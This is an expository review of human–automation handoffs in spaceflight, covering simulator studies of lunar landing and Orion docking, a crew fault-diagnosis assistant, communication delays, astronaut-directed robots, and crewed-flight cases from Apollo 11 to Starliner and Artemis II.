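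The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of reports on near misses. Tolker-Nielsen points out that if Schiaparelli's warning flag had cleared after 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other root causes. The next mission would then have used the same parachute model and faulty logic, both backed by a successful flight. Some of the five successful lunar landers may have come equally close to disaster. Their operators could publish how close each flight came to its limits, for example by reporting the largest difference between predicted and measured altitude. If that difference had reached 90% of the permitted maximum over a smooth plain, engineers would have good reason to worry about flying the lander over a crater.

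Crash reports are a biased sample for judging whether a person could have helped, because they cover the flights a good pilot might have saved but none of the successful ones a pilot might have spoiled. Beresheet may be a case where intervening did harm. SpaceIL's preliminary findings in 2019 suggested that after one of the lander's two motion sensors failed, a command meant to fix the problem set off the events that shut down the main engine.

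## Experiments with pilots and crews in simulators, habitats and the space station

Crash investigators can only estimate whether a pilot would have saved a lander. In a simulator, researchers can have many pilots fly the same landing, record both harmful and useful interventions, and change one condition at a time. But nobody's life is at risk in a simulator, and the researchers have to program every surprise. Practice habitats and the International Space Station are more realistic, but studies there usually involve only a few people.

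### Taking control of a lunar lander

In *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions*, Hainley, Duda and colleagues (2013) studied what happens when a lander switches from autopilot to manual control. Thirteen people with flight simulator experience flew a simulation of Altair, a lunar lander from NASA's Constellation programme. After training, each flew 24 approaches that began on autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes.

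In the easiest mode, the pilot controlled only the lander's forward and backward tilt. In the next, the pilot also controlled its sideways tilt and the direction it faced. The computer managed the rate of descent in both of these modes, but in the hardest mode the pilot adjusted it too, in small steps. On half the approaches, the landing point moved at the moment of the switch, so the pilot had to correct the lander's course while getting used to the controls.

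The pilots rated their own workload. They also answered a simple two-choice signal while flying, and slower answers suggested that the lander was taking up more of their attention. To measure how well the pilots were following events, the researchers had them call out altitude, fuel and terrain hazards, and checked the callouts for accuracy.

In *Lunar landing*, an earlier thesis on the same experiment, Hainley (2011) reports that all 13 pilots ranked their workload as lowest before the switch and highest during it. Their responses to the signal became slower and their callouts less accurate, and both effects grew with the number of controls they had to handle. Pilots also followed the planned tilt less closely when the landing point moved, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 2,000 such experiments. Altair's weight and slow response made all of this harder.

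The takeover budget described earlier ends once the vehicle responds to the pilot. Hainley's results suggest that a takeover still affects pilots after that point, because those who have just taken control notice less about their fuel and the ground. This is a particular problem at an unmapped site, where the pilot most needs to watch the ground. A pilot who takes over only the forward tilt and leaves the rest to the computer will probably have more attention left for the view.

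A real takeover would probably be harder than those in the experiment. The pilots had trained recently and could expect a switch, because every approach included one. An astronaut on the way to Mars might have gone months without practice and would first have to notice that something was wrong.

A takeover is worthwhile only if the pilot also chooses a better landing site than the software would. In Chua, Feigh and Braun (2010), *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing*, pilots matched or beat an automated system in only 18% of the relevant cases, and they needed more fuel. This comparison extrapolated from data on pilots in earlier experiments. It is reasonable evidence that software is better at weighing known factors such as slope and distance. But if researchers score sites by the same factors the software uses to choose them, a pilot who rejects a site for some other good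 reason gets no credit.

### Docking Orion by hand

NASA designed its Orion capsule to dock automatically but requires that the crew also be able to dock it by hand. To judge whether a spacecraft is easy enough to fly, NASA uses the Cooper-Harper scale, published in 1969. After flying a task, a test pilot answers a series of questions about how precisely the vehicle flew and how much effort that took. The answers lead to a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

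Ratings of 1 to 3 form Level 1, which NASA requires for normal operations. Level 2, from 4 to 6, may be acceptable in some abnormal conditions. Level 3, from 7 to 9, is acceptable only for reaching a safe state after a major failure. A pilot who achieves the precision the testers want can still give a Level 2 rating if achieving it took too much work. The steps on the scale are not equal, so researchers report medians and counts instead of means.

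*Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*, by Stephens, Vos and colleagues, describes two tests with this scale in a simulated cockpit in Houston. In 2008, ten astronauts flew the last 6 m before docking with the International Space Station at 3 cm per second, which takes a little over three minutes. The testers wanted contact within 2.5 cm of the centre of the port and within 3 mm per second of the planned speed. Each astronaut docked with a steady station and with a slowly swaying one.

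Every docking met those targets. Nine of the ten astronauts gave Level 1 ratings in both cases. The tenth gave a 4 for the steady station and a 5 for the swaying one, which had changed direction just before contact and forced a last-moment correction.

Several astronauts found the controls too coarse when the station swayed, because each push on the hand controller changed Orion's speed by either 3 or 9 mm per second. The permitted error in closing speed was only 3 mm per second. When the station was steady, each push changed the speed by 1.5 or 3 mm per second.

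In 2010, five astronauts in a simulator started about 90 m from the station, lined Orion up with the docking port and brought it to a stop. All five gave Level 1 ratings and reported a very low workload. However, several of them sometimes pushed the controller the wrong way, usually when correcting a sideways drift, and had to think about which direction to push. If Orion is drifting sideways at 1.5 cm per second and the pilot applies a push of that size in the wrong direction, the drift doubles to 3 cm per second and takes two correct pushes to stop. This is easy to correct from 90 m away with plenty of time, but the same mistake would be more serious close to the port or during an emergency.

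Conditions in both tests were easier than in a real flight. The astronauts wore office clothes instead of spacesuits and gloves, had unlimited time to get used to the simulator, and saw perfect navigation data on their displays. The computer kept Orion pointing the right way throughout. The astronauts were also already in control when each run began, so the tests did not include a takeover.

The results show that a well-prepared astronaut can dock Orion when the spacecraft is working properly and its instruments are accurate. Nine of the ten ratings were Level 1, but that could happen even if as few as 56% of astronauts in general would give that rating. The engineers had started with about 100 tasks that a crew might fly by hand on a trip to the station, and cut the list to 11, partly by removing unlikely ones. This made sensible use of limited simulator time, but a condition they didn't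 model may require one of the tasks they removed. The Artemis II crew later flew Orion by hand in space.

### An assistant that diagnoses faults

A crew far from Earth will spend much more time looking after equipment than flying by hand. Researchers at Texas A&M University built a software assistant called Daphne-AT to help crews deal with faults in life support, such as a failure of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Like ordinary fault protection, it raises an alert when a sensor reading leaves its normal range. It then suggests likely causes and shows the crew what to do by searching a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked facts about components, their known faults and the procedures for fixing them.

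In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested the virtual assistant Daphne-AT with 12 people whose average age was about 25. Each person worked in a virtual copy of a NASA practice habitat and faced five faults with the assistant and five without it. They resolved an average of 4.1 faults with the assistant and 2.7 without it. Their workload fell from about 66 without the assistant to 46 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance alone would produce differences this large in only about one in 500 experiments.

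The effect on awareness was less clear. The first report described a marginal improvement, but the later journal paper, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), found no significant change in the total awareness score. Participants still felt that they understood the situation better and that it demanded less of their attention.

The researchers then took Daphne-AT to HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days at a time. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first mission, in which each crew member individually handled six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then handled six harder faults together, again half with the assistant. The paper reported significant improvements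 in all results so far. After more missions, however, Texas A&M Engineering reported that the assistant made no significant difference to how quickly people in HERA resolved faults.

Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks training and experience account for part of the difference. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews included engineers and pilots who had more time with the assistant and more practice with the faults. People who already know a procedure have little to gain from software that finds it for them. If he is right, Daphne-AT would be most useful for faults that a crew has not practised or has forgotten how to handle.

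The HERA sample may also have been too small to show a real benefit. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants on four missions, although Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four. If the assistant's average improvement in people's times were half the standard deviation of that improvement across people, a study of 16 people would detect it less than half the time. The group sessions provide even weaker evidence, since four crews allow only four independent comparisons. Even if the assistant made no difference, all four crews would do better in the same condition one time in eight.

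Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that speech recognition worked much worse in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes, a problem that a test with students at desks was unlikely to reveal. The team had to abandon the language interface for these missions, even though crew members with their hands full of equipment needed to use the assistant by voice.

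### When the assistant is unsure

The first version of Daphne-AT could not use information from the crew. If a reading could mean either a clogged filter or a broken sensor, the software could not take into account that someone had checked the filter. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would prompt the crew to check and then revise its diagnosis. The crew's observations would serve as a second sensor, which the lost landers described earlier often needed.

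A later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), tested how people use uncertain diagnoses. Each participant diagnosed simulated faults with an assistant in two sessions. In one, the assistant described the likelihood of each cause in words. In the other, it gave numbers and detailed reasons. Only half the faults had a fairly clear cause. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations helped most in those cases.

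This suggests that the assistant should show its evidence, especially when its confidence is low. But if the true cause is missing from the knowledge graph, the assistant may recommend the wrong procedure with high confidence, and a detailed explanation could make the mistake more persuasive. Researchers could test this by removing a few faults from the graph without telling the participants and counting how many still followed the advice.

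Crews might also trust the assistant differently once they knew it well. On a survey of trust in automation, the laboratory group averaged 30.7, while HERA crew members averaged 26.0 when working alone and 30.6 when working together. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory group and the lone crew members could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 4.1 points. Average trust matters less than whether people trust the assistant when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which a single score for each session cannot measure.

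### Delayed conversations and independent crews

Even with a good assistant, a crew near Mars would rely on Earth for much of its planning and analysis. In NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project, Frank and colleagues tested how communication delays affect this work. Crews and flight controllers worked through ordinary tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies in a mock-up habitat. The one-way delay was a few seconds (as at the Moon), 50 seconds (as at a nearby asteroid) or 300 seconds (as at Mars when it is fairly close). In some runs the teams used the space station's normal methods, and in others they had better displays for procedures and alarms and could send text messages.

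Workload generally rose with the delay, both in the habitat and on the ground, but the new tools reduced it. When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with normal methods but stayed level or fell with the new tools. One possible reason is that people still try to hold a conversation when a reply takes 100 seconds, but plan to work alone when it takes ten minutes. The ratings measure how hard people felt they were working, so they do not show whether a crew would have survived a real emergency.

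The project later moved to the space station, where astronauts spent seven months using the project's software to look after a water-quality analyser and some laptops that controllers on Earth normally manage. These were sensible systems to start with because a mistake would do little harm, but for the same reason the trial provides little evidence about how a crew would handle a serious fault like the 2013 cooling failure.

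Kintz, Chou and colleagues (2016) studied delayed voice communication on the station in *Impact of Communication Delays to and from the International Space Station on Self-Reported Individual and Team Behavior and Performance*. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground did some tasks with normal communication and others with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. With the delay, the astronauts reported lower well-being and worse communication, and participants felt more stressed and frustrated. In interviews, the astronauts said they had the most trouble with tasks that required a lot of talking or gave them little freedom to act alone. Because only three astronauts took part, the results could depend heavily on individual temperament, but the findings fit those from the mock-up habitat.

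Giving the crew more freedom may remove some of the harm that communication delay causes. In *High Versus Low Crewmember Autonomy in Space Simulation Environments*, Kanas, Saylor and colleagues (2010) compared periods when crews followed schedules from outside with periods when they planned their own work. The settings included a 105-day simulated flight to Mars in Moscow. The crews liked planning their own work and still met their goals, but people in mission control became somewhat anxious and confused about their role. Training for independent crews should therefore include the controllers, who would have to learn when to stay out of the crew's decisions.

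A crew that plans its own day also has to avoid scheduling two people on the same equipment, or a task before the one it depends on. In Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025), *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, 16 people in HERA each scheduled a day's work for their whole crew. Those who had software aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules than those without, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study with two groups of eight can reliably detect only differences of at least about one and a half times the typical spread among individuals, so the aids may well have helped even though this study could not establish it.

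### Steering robots on Earth from orbit

Astronauts orbiting the Moon or Mars could control robots on the surface with a much shorter delay than people on Earth could. European researchers have rehearsed this for more than a decade by having astronauts on the space station control robots on Earth.

Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin*, trace how the experiments developed. The early Haptics tests used a joystick that moved along a single axis and pushed back against the astronaut's hand. Researchers used it to measure how well people control such a device in weightlessness, and later linked it to another on the ground for a remote handshake. In Kontur-2, astronauts controlled robots over a direct radio link with a very short delay, but each session could last only the eight to ten minutes that the station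 was in range. Later experiments sent signals through relay satellites, which allowed sessions of almost any length but raised the round-trip delay to about 0.8 seconds.

Two of these later experiments divided the work between astronaut and robot differently. In SUPVIS Justin, astronauts told a humanoid robot what to do, and it worked out the movements itself. Analog-1 combined such commands with direct steering, in which the astronaut moved the robot's arm and felt the forces on it.

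Delay has a large effect on which method works best. If an astronaut drives a robot at half a metre per second and the signal's round trip takes 0.8 seconds, the robot moves 40 cm between taking a picture of an obstacle and receiving the command to stop, even if the astronaut reacts instantly. With a 10-second round trip, which is plausible for controlling a lunar robot from Earth, it moves 5 m. According to Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon*, a longer delay also makes it harder for astronauts to feel present at the site, and so makes autonomy more attractive.

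### How control changes hands

The Surface Avatar experiments, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency ran from 2022 to 2025, gave astronauts a team of robots and let them choose how to control each one. ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth* lists the choice of control mode among the main subjects of study. In the first main session, in July 2023, a humanoid, a rover and a robotic lander took turns on shared tasks, according to Lii, Krueger and colleagues (2024). In January 2024, two robots handled the same object at once.

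Bauer and colleagues explain how the humanoid robot Rollin' Justin selects which actions to offer. It starts with all possible actions involving known objects, removes any that aren't on an approved list, and works out how many steps each remaining action would need. It can then hide actions that need too many steps or involve objects too far away. The astronaut picks from the resulting short menu, an arrangement close to level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. To save time, the robot doesn't check every movement in detail before showing the menu, so it sometimes offers an action it can't carry out.

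The astronaut can also steer the robot directly with a joystick and a device that transmits force. Only one method works at a time. An astronaut who is steering can give the robot a task at any moment, but the hand controls then stop working until the robot finishes it. This rule prevents conflicting commands and does little harm when the robot is picking up a tube. On a crewed lander, it would keep the pilot from taking over when the automatic system was making a mistake.

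Switching to direct control caused a problem like the mismatched throttles described earlier. If Justin's hand was half closed and the astronaut's control was fully open, the hand would jump open as soon as the astronaut took over. The engineers changed the software so that the hand stays still until the astronaut's control passes through the matching position. If Justin is holding something, the hand also locks, and the astronaut has to unlock it before letting go.

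Even when the astronaut steers the robot directly, its software uses the onboard cameras to detect obstacles and slows the robot down before a collision. The astronaut moves a virtual copy of the robot on the screen. The copy responds at once, and the real robot follows. This makes the delay easier to tolerate, but the copy can't show the astronaut when the real robot's wheels start to slip.

Leidner (2023) describes another arrangement, in which the robot uses its sensors to detect when a task has gone wrong and alerts the crew so that they can take over. This is efficient because the crew doesn't have to watch every robot, but it depends on the robot detecting its own failure.

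### The last Surface Avatar session

In the final session, on 24 July 2025, the NASA astronaut Jonny Kim directed four robots at a simulated Martian site near Munich. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes how Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for sample containers on its own and brought them to a handover station. Spot missed one container, detected the error and picked it up on the second try. Kim combined direct steering with ready-made commands to have the robot Justin carry the containers to a lander. In earlier sessions, an astronaut had to steer some of the robots constantly, so two could not work at once.

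Kim then sent a rover called Interact to a cave, with a small four-legged robot named Bert in its basket. He used the rover's arm to move a boulder and set Bert down. The team on the ground had secretly jammed one of Bert's legs. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that Kim had Bert try several ways of walking and rated each one until it found a stable gait on three legs. He then steered Bert through the cave by hand, using its camera. He finished every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours.

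Kim delegated the searching and carrying but took direct control in the cave, roughly as the designers had hoped. In ESA's *A robotic real time strategy game in space* (2025), he compared the work to playing a strategy video game. The jammed leg is a useful example of shared problem-solving, since Bert could try new movements but needed a person to judge them. The fault surprised Kim, but it was only partly a test of the unexpected because the engineers had chosen it and had already given Bert software that could learn to walk again.

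Kim could also type questions to NealAI, a chat assistant that used a small language model running on computers at the site. NealAI first classifies the astronaut's question and then looks up the relevant information (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025, *NealAI*). If an astronaut asks how to pick up a container and Justin can't yet do it, Justin's planning software works out the missing steps, such as locating the handover station and driving there. The language model then turns those steps into a readable answer. Each call to the model took 4.5 seconds on average.

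NealAI could not retain earlier questions, because longer conversations made its answers worse. A filter blocked anything outside the mission, including Kim's attempts to test the system with arithmetic. These restrictions make sense for an assistant that explains how to operate equipment, but an assistant for an unfamiliar emergency would need to retain the conversation and might have to answer questions that nobody had expected.

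The experiments indicate that astronauts with little training can direct several robots from nearby, with a delay of under a second, at a site that engineers have prepared. This is narrower than the claim by Alin Albu-Schäffer, who directs DLR's robotics institute, that the team had met all the technical requirements for controlling complex robotic missions on Mars. Justin recognised objects by printed markers stuck to them, which would be absent on an unexplored surface. The sessions had no comparison group. Astronauts completed all their assigned tasks in the first six sessions, but a 61% chance of success in each session would still produce that result 5% of the time.

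The sessions so far show what astronauts choose to delegate, but not whether they choose well. The researchers could learn more by making the tasks hard enough for some astronauts to fail. They could also ask each astronaut to do similar tasks by direct steering alone, by delegation alone, and with a free choice between the two, then compare the times and errors.

### Why engineers keep people in control

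Design teams consider more than performance when they decide how much control to give people. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, a Colorado School of Mines study, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals from different companies in November 2023. The study collected the opinions of people who build autonomous systems, but it did not test anyone's performance.

One of the five said their company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust, even though an abort at the wrong time could make the situation more dangerous. Another had given astronauts a role the system didn't need, so they would feel involved during a long mission. A third did not trust operators until they had developed a feel for how things move in space. These accounts fit the earlier calculation, in which a crew's veto did harm once the software was reliable enough. But the interviewees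 also thought people understand a whole situation better than a computer does and should be able to step in after an unexpected failure.

The five participants disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. Some expected it to pay for itself over several missions, while one described it as "spending $100 to save a nickel". Cost can therefore decide how much authority the software gets, even when engineers agree on what would be safest. Most of the five were managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so a study of operators might find more support for manual control. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping people as supervisors who intervene directly only when needed. This advice is reasonable, but it does not cover the hardest part, recognising in time when intervention is needed.

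### Comparing simulators with habitats

In the lunar-landing experiment, 13 people flew 312 approaches. Habitat studies produce data much more slowly. A study like the Daphne-AT trial would need about 34 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit half as large as the variation between people. With four people per 45-day mission, that would take nine missions and more than a year of habitat time.

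More simulator runs can't make up for a difference between the simulator and a real mission, however. Daphne-AT clearly helped graduate students in the laboratory, but the benefit did not carry over to experienced crews in the habitat. Because both the people and the setting changed, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference. Testing some experienced crews in the laboratory and some students in the habitat would separate the two effects. Researchers could reasonably start with the laboratory tests, which would be cheap.

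The experiments show most clearly that preparation helps. Astronauts who had practised as much as they wanted found docking easy. Crews in the mock-up habitat coped better with delay when they had tools designed for it, and HERA crews who knew their procedures did not need an assistant to find them. The experiments also show that how people and machines exchange information can matter as much as who is formally in charge. Some astronauts pushed Orion's controller the wrong way, and pilots who had just taken over a lander paid less attention to its fuel.

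None of these experiments tested how well people take over after months without practice, the condition that worried Bainbridge most. A simulator study could test this without a habitat. Researchers could train two groups of pilots to land, test one group the next day and the other six months later, and include a failure on only a few approaches so that the pilots wouldn't know when to expect it.

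## The record of crewed flights: when people took over and what happened

Crews on real flights have sometimes had to take over when they were exhausted, out of practice or in danger, conditions that researchers can hardly reproduce in a simulator. There are few such cases, and in most of them the crew, the software and ground control shared authority, so only a step-by-step account can show who decided what.

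### Apollo 11: five alarms and a field of rocks

On 20 July 1969, software flew Apollo 11's lander through most of its descent to the Moon while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin monitored it. Don Eyles, who helped write that software, gives the timing of each step in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004).

On Apollo 11, the software checked whether the landing radar's altitude readings were plausible, but it could not use them until the crew and ground control approved. About five minutes into the engine burn, the radar and the computer's own estimate of altitude differed by about 2,900 feet (880 m). Houston accepted the difference, Aldrin typed in the approval, and the gap soon shrank to 900 feet. Later landers left this kind of decision to software, and on HAKUTO-R the software got it wrong.

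While Aldrin was checking the radar, the computer raised an alarm, code 1202. It had more work than it could finish, because a fault in the connection to a different radar was using about 13% of its processing time. Armstrong asked Houston what the alarm meant. Steve Bales, a guidance officer, had to recommend continuing or aborting. Jack Garman, a colleague in a back room, advised him to continue, the flight director agreed, and another astronaut radioed the answer to the crew. All this took about half a minute.

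The controllers could answer so quickly because they had recently trained for such alarms. Eleven days before launch, a training supervisor set off a similar alarm in a simulated landing. Bales could not work out what it was and aborted, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. The supervisor rebuked the team and gave them four more hours of alarm training the next day. After a review, the rule for a 1202 alarm was to continue unless it came too often or the lander strayed from its path. Without that preparation, even an expert might have aborted. Eyles (1989) recalls that this was his own instinct on hearing the alarm.

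The first alarm came about seven minutes before touchdown. A crew near Mars would have waited more than six minutes for an answer from Earth, even with the planets at their closest, so they would have had to decide for themselves using whatever list of alarms they had aboard.

Three more alarms followed within about 40 seconds, just as the lander tilted forward and the crew first saw the landing site. Armstrong said later that the alarms had kept most of his attention inside the cockpit. When he looked out, he saw that the automatic path would end just short of a large crater, among very large rocks. At 650 feet (about 200 m) he took control of the lander's tilt and flew low over the rocks. Twelve seconds later he also took control of the rate of descent, using a switch that changed it by one foot per second with each flick. The computer still calculated the thrust needed to hold that rate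 and kept the lander steady whenever he released the stick. In Hainley's simulator study, the hardest manual mode gave pilots much the same controls.

Armstrong flew this way for about two and a half minutes, and towards the end the dust made his sideways speed hard to judge. The software had no information about rocks, so this is a clear case of a person at a window correcting a mistake about the outside world. It is harder to say how much he reduced the danger, because Apollo crews flew all six landings by hand and there are no automatic ones to compare.

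The lander had another problem that neither the crew nor the controllers had to deal with. The software had wrong data about the engine, so the throttle control was barely stable and the thrust swung up and down during the descent, but the landing succeeded. A similar error had caused trouble on the lander's uncrewed first flight in January 1968. Engineers had changed the engine's starting procedure without telling the programmers. Thrust built up more slowly than the software allowed for, so the software switched off a healthy engine. Houston then turned off the computer and achieved the flight's main objectives by remote command.

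### Mir: a manual docking that was the hazard

In February 1997, the Russian commander Vasily Tsibliyev was approaching the space station Mir in a Soyuz capsule when the automatic system went slightly out of alignment in the last few metres. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* records that he docked by hand. Four months later, he crashed a seven-tonne cargo ship into Mir while controlling it manually.

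The Progress cargo ships normally docked by themselves with a radar system named Kurs. Ukraine made Kurs, and after the Soviet Union broke up, the price rose beyond what Russia could afford, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. Russian managers hoped to replace Kurs with Toru, a backup that let a cosmonaut on Mir steer the cargo ship by radio while watching the picture from the ship's camera.

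Ellis's *Collision in Space* describes how the tests went beyond the backup's intended use. Cosmonauts had previously taken over with Toru only within 200 m of the station, and the flight rules required them to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than 1 km away. In March, controllers had Tsibliyev take over at 8 km. No picture appeared on his monitor, and the ship missed Mir by somewhere between 30 and 200 m. Controllers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the next attempt, which also left Tsibliyev without any measurement of distance or speed.

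On 25 June, Tsibliyev took over at 6 km with the ship closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge its speed from how quickly Mir grew on the screen. An object at distance *r* approaching at speed *v* appears to grow by a fraction *v*/*r* each second. At 3 km, the planned speed would have enlarged the image by 1.7% in ten seconds and the actual speed by 2.2%. Few people could see that difference on a good display, and Tsibliyev was looking at a blurred station against moving clouds. Controllers had also told him to save fuel, which discouraged him from braking early.

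He realised that the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 m away, a minute before it hit the station at about 3 metres per second. If he braked steadily, those figures imply that the ship was closing at 5.3 metres per second when he started and needed about 365 m to stop, so he began braking roughly 20 seconds too late. He also thrust sideways to try to miss the station. NASA's later simulations indicated that the ship would have missed if he had made no final manoeuvre.

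The collision punctured the Spektr module. The crew had about 28 minutes before the falling pressure would have forced them to leave. Aleksandr Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so the crew knew which module to seal. They cleared the cables from its hatch and closed it in about 11 minutes. Mir was now spinning, and its computer and instruments were not working. According to NASA, Michael Foale held up his thumb against the stars to estimate the rate of spin, the crew radioed the estimate to Moscow, and controllers there fired Mir's engines to stop it.

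A Russian commission blamed Tsibliyev and Lazutkin "beyond any doubt", AP reported. Tsibliyev made the final errors, but ground control had chosen the distance and removed the radar. It had also given him the task when he had had two days of rest in four months and had not practised on a Toru simulator since before launch. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator, some missed the docking port or hit the station, although many of those runs used a wrongly balanced ship that was harder to control. Tsibliyev had control of the steering but lacked the information he needed to use that control. In February, by contrast, he had been aboard the vehicle he was steering and only metres from the port.

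### Nauka: a module that pushed against the station

On 29 July 2021, a new Russian laboratory called Nauka docked with the International Space Station. *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021) reports that its thrusters began to fire about three hours later, as two cosmonauts were preparing to open its hatch. According to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin*, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, said that a brief software failure had triggered a command to fire the engines and withdraw from the station, although the module was still docked.

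The station's software detected the drift and commanded the older Zvezda module to fire its thrusters to counter it, and a docked Progress ship then completed the correction, according to a Space.com report quoted in Super Punch's *The International Space Station lost attitude control for close to an hour* (2021). In Houston, an attitude control officer confirmed that the station had lost control of its orientation, and he and a colleague led the reconfiguration that let Zvezda take over, according to their employer, Odyssey (2021). Houston could therefore help resist the rotation, but the Russian side was responsible for Nauka's engines.

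The flight director, Zebulon Scoville, called it a "force fight" between the two sets of thrusters. NASA first reported a tilt of 45 degrees, but SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) gives a total of 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The station was out of position for 47 minutes, so it turned an average of only about 11 degrees a minute. This gave people time to act, although Scoville was relieved to see the solar arrays still attached.

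The rotation also turned the station's antenna away from its relay satellites. CosmoQuest's *Russia Plays Pinball With ISS and Scores TILT* (2021) reports that this cut contact with the ground for 11 minutes in all. Engineers usually assume that the wait for contact, *w* in the rule *T* < 2*d* + *h* + *w*, depends on schedules and geometry, but here the fault itself lengthened it. The crew's most powerful option was to leave on the two crew ships, which were ready to depart within minutes. A crew on the way to Mars would not have that option.

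### Starliner: five thrusters lost near the station

In June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. As they approached the space station, software shut off five of the thrusters, one after another. The capsule could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was weaker, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), a summary of NASA's investigation.

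Williams described the sequence in an interview for the USS Constitution Museum's *Episode 1*. Under the mission's rules, the flight director in Houston was in charge while the radio worked, and Wilmore would have been in charge if it had failed. In practice, authority moved several times in little more than an hour:

| Stage | Who steered | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to about 265 m | Software | Houston, following the flight plan |
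| Hold at about 265 m | Wilmore | Houston told the crew to go manual |
| Thruster tests | Nobody, so the capsule drifted | Houston fired each thruster once Wilmore let go of the controls |
| About 265 m to 200 m | Wilmore | Crew and Houston together |
| 200 m to docking | Software | Houston, after the crew expressed doubts |

Wilmore took over because the software would otherwise have ended the approach and moved the capsule away from the station. The capsule also needed thrusters to hold its position for re-entry, and nobody knew why these were failing. The investigators later agreed that backing away to try again or return to Earth could have made the problem worse and increased the risk to the crew's lives. Retreating is normally the cautious response to a fault near a station, but engineers had written the automatic retreat for a ship that could still fly safely afterward.

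The crew could stop and test the thrusters because the capsule was outside the 200 m zone that visiting ships must not enter without permission to dock. Wilmore kept the capsule pointing at the station so that its navigation camera could track it. Before each test, Williams relayed the call for Wilmore to take his hands off the controls. The capsule then floated freely while controllers fired one thruster, and they asked whether the crew had heard it.

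Some of the thrusters still worked, but weakly. The software had stopped using any that fell below half their expected thrust, and controllers changed that threshold during the approach to keep them in use. They recovered four of the five thrusters. The capsule still did not meet a flight rule requiring it to withstand two further failures, but the crew and the flight director decided to go ahead.

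Both astronauts were reluctant to hand control back to the automatic system because it might have been causing the trouble. Mission control in Houston could see pressure readings from inside the thrusters that the cockpit did not display, and these suggested that the fault was in the thrusters. The software completed the docking. The crew had planned to pause at 10 m if it failed again, and then either dock by hand or back out.

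A month later, Wilmore told reporters he had been tempted to give Starliner's handling a 1, the best mark on the Cooper-Harper scale, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). Boeing had an obvious interest in publicising that remark, and the flight as a whole does not deserve a 1 because the capsule lost the ability to move forward. Barber (2025) reports that Starliner also has a backup mode that sends the pilot's commands straight to the thrusters. This mode could bypass faulty software but would not restore lost thrust.

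NASA released its findings in February 2026. The key findings, reproduced in SpaceQ (2026), state that manual flying did not contribute to the shutdowns. The probable direct causes included propellant partly vaporising and swollen Teflon seals restricting its flow. The investigators traced these to weak systems engineering at Boeing, NASA's hands-off contract, and a culture that accepted greater risk to have two companies flying crews. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

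The investigators were far more critical of what happened after the docking. Everyone knew who was in charge during the approach, but in the months of argument over how to bring the crew home, the roles of two NASA programmes and Boeing overlapped and their authority was unclear. A member of NASA's safety panel thought that declaring a mishap straight after docking would have settled who should decide. The capsule returned to Earth in September without a crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, and the investigators concluded that losing the one remaining backup would have killed any crew aboard.

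### Artemis II: flying Orion by hand

On Artemis II, pilots flew the Orion capsule by hand to measure how well it handled. About three hours after launch on 1 April 2026, Orion separated from its rocket's upper stage and automatically turned around to face it. The commander, Reid Wiseman, and the pilot, Victor Glover, then took manual control with Houston's permission. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes Glover closing in from about 300 feet (90 m) to about 30 feet (9 m), aiming at a docking target inside the top of the stage. He backed off and repeated the exercise with a target on the stage's side. After about 70 minutes, the software flew Orion away.

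Manual control of Orion still depends on software. According to NASA, a pilot uses one hand controller to turn the capsule and another to move it, and the flight software selects which of 24 thrusters to fire. The crew also has backup switches in case a hand controller or display breaks.

Glover found pitch and yaw "very snappy and responsive" but roll very slow. He could make small, well-balanced movements once he had set the camera's zoom correctly. Engineers can compare each of these comments with the simulator, which makes them more useful than general praise. But they are not Cooper-Harper ratings, so they cannot be compared directly with the Level 1 scores that most astronauts gave Orion on the ground.

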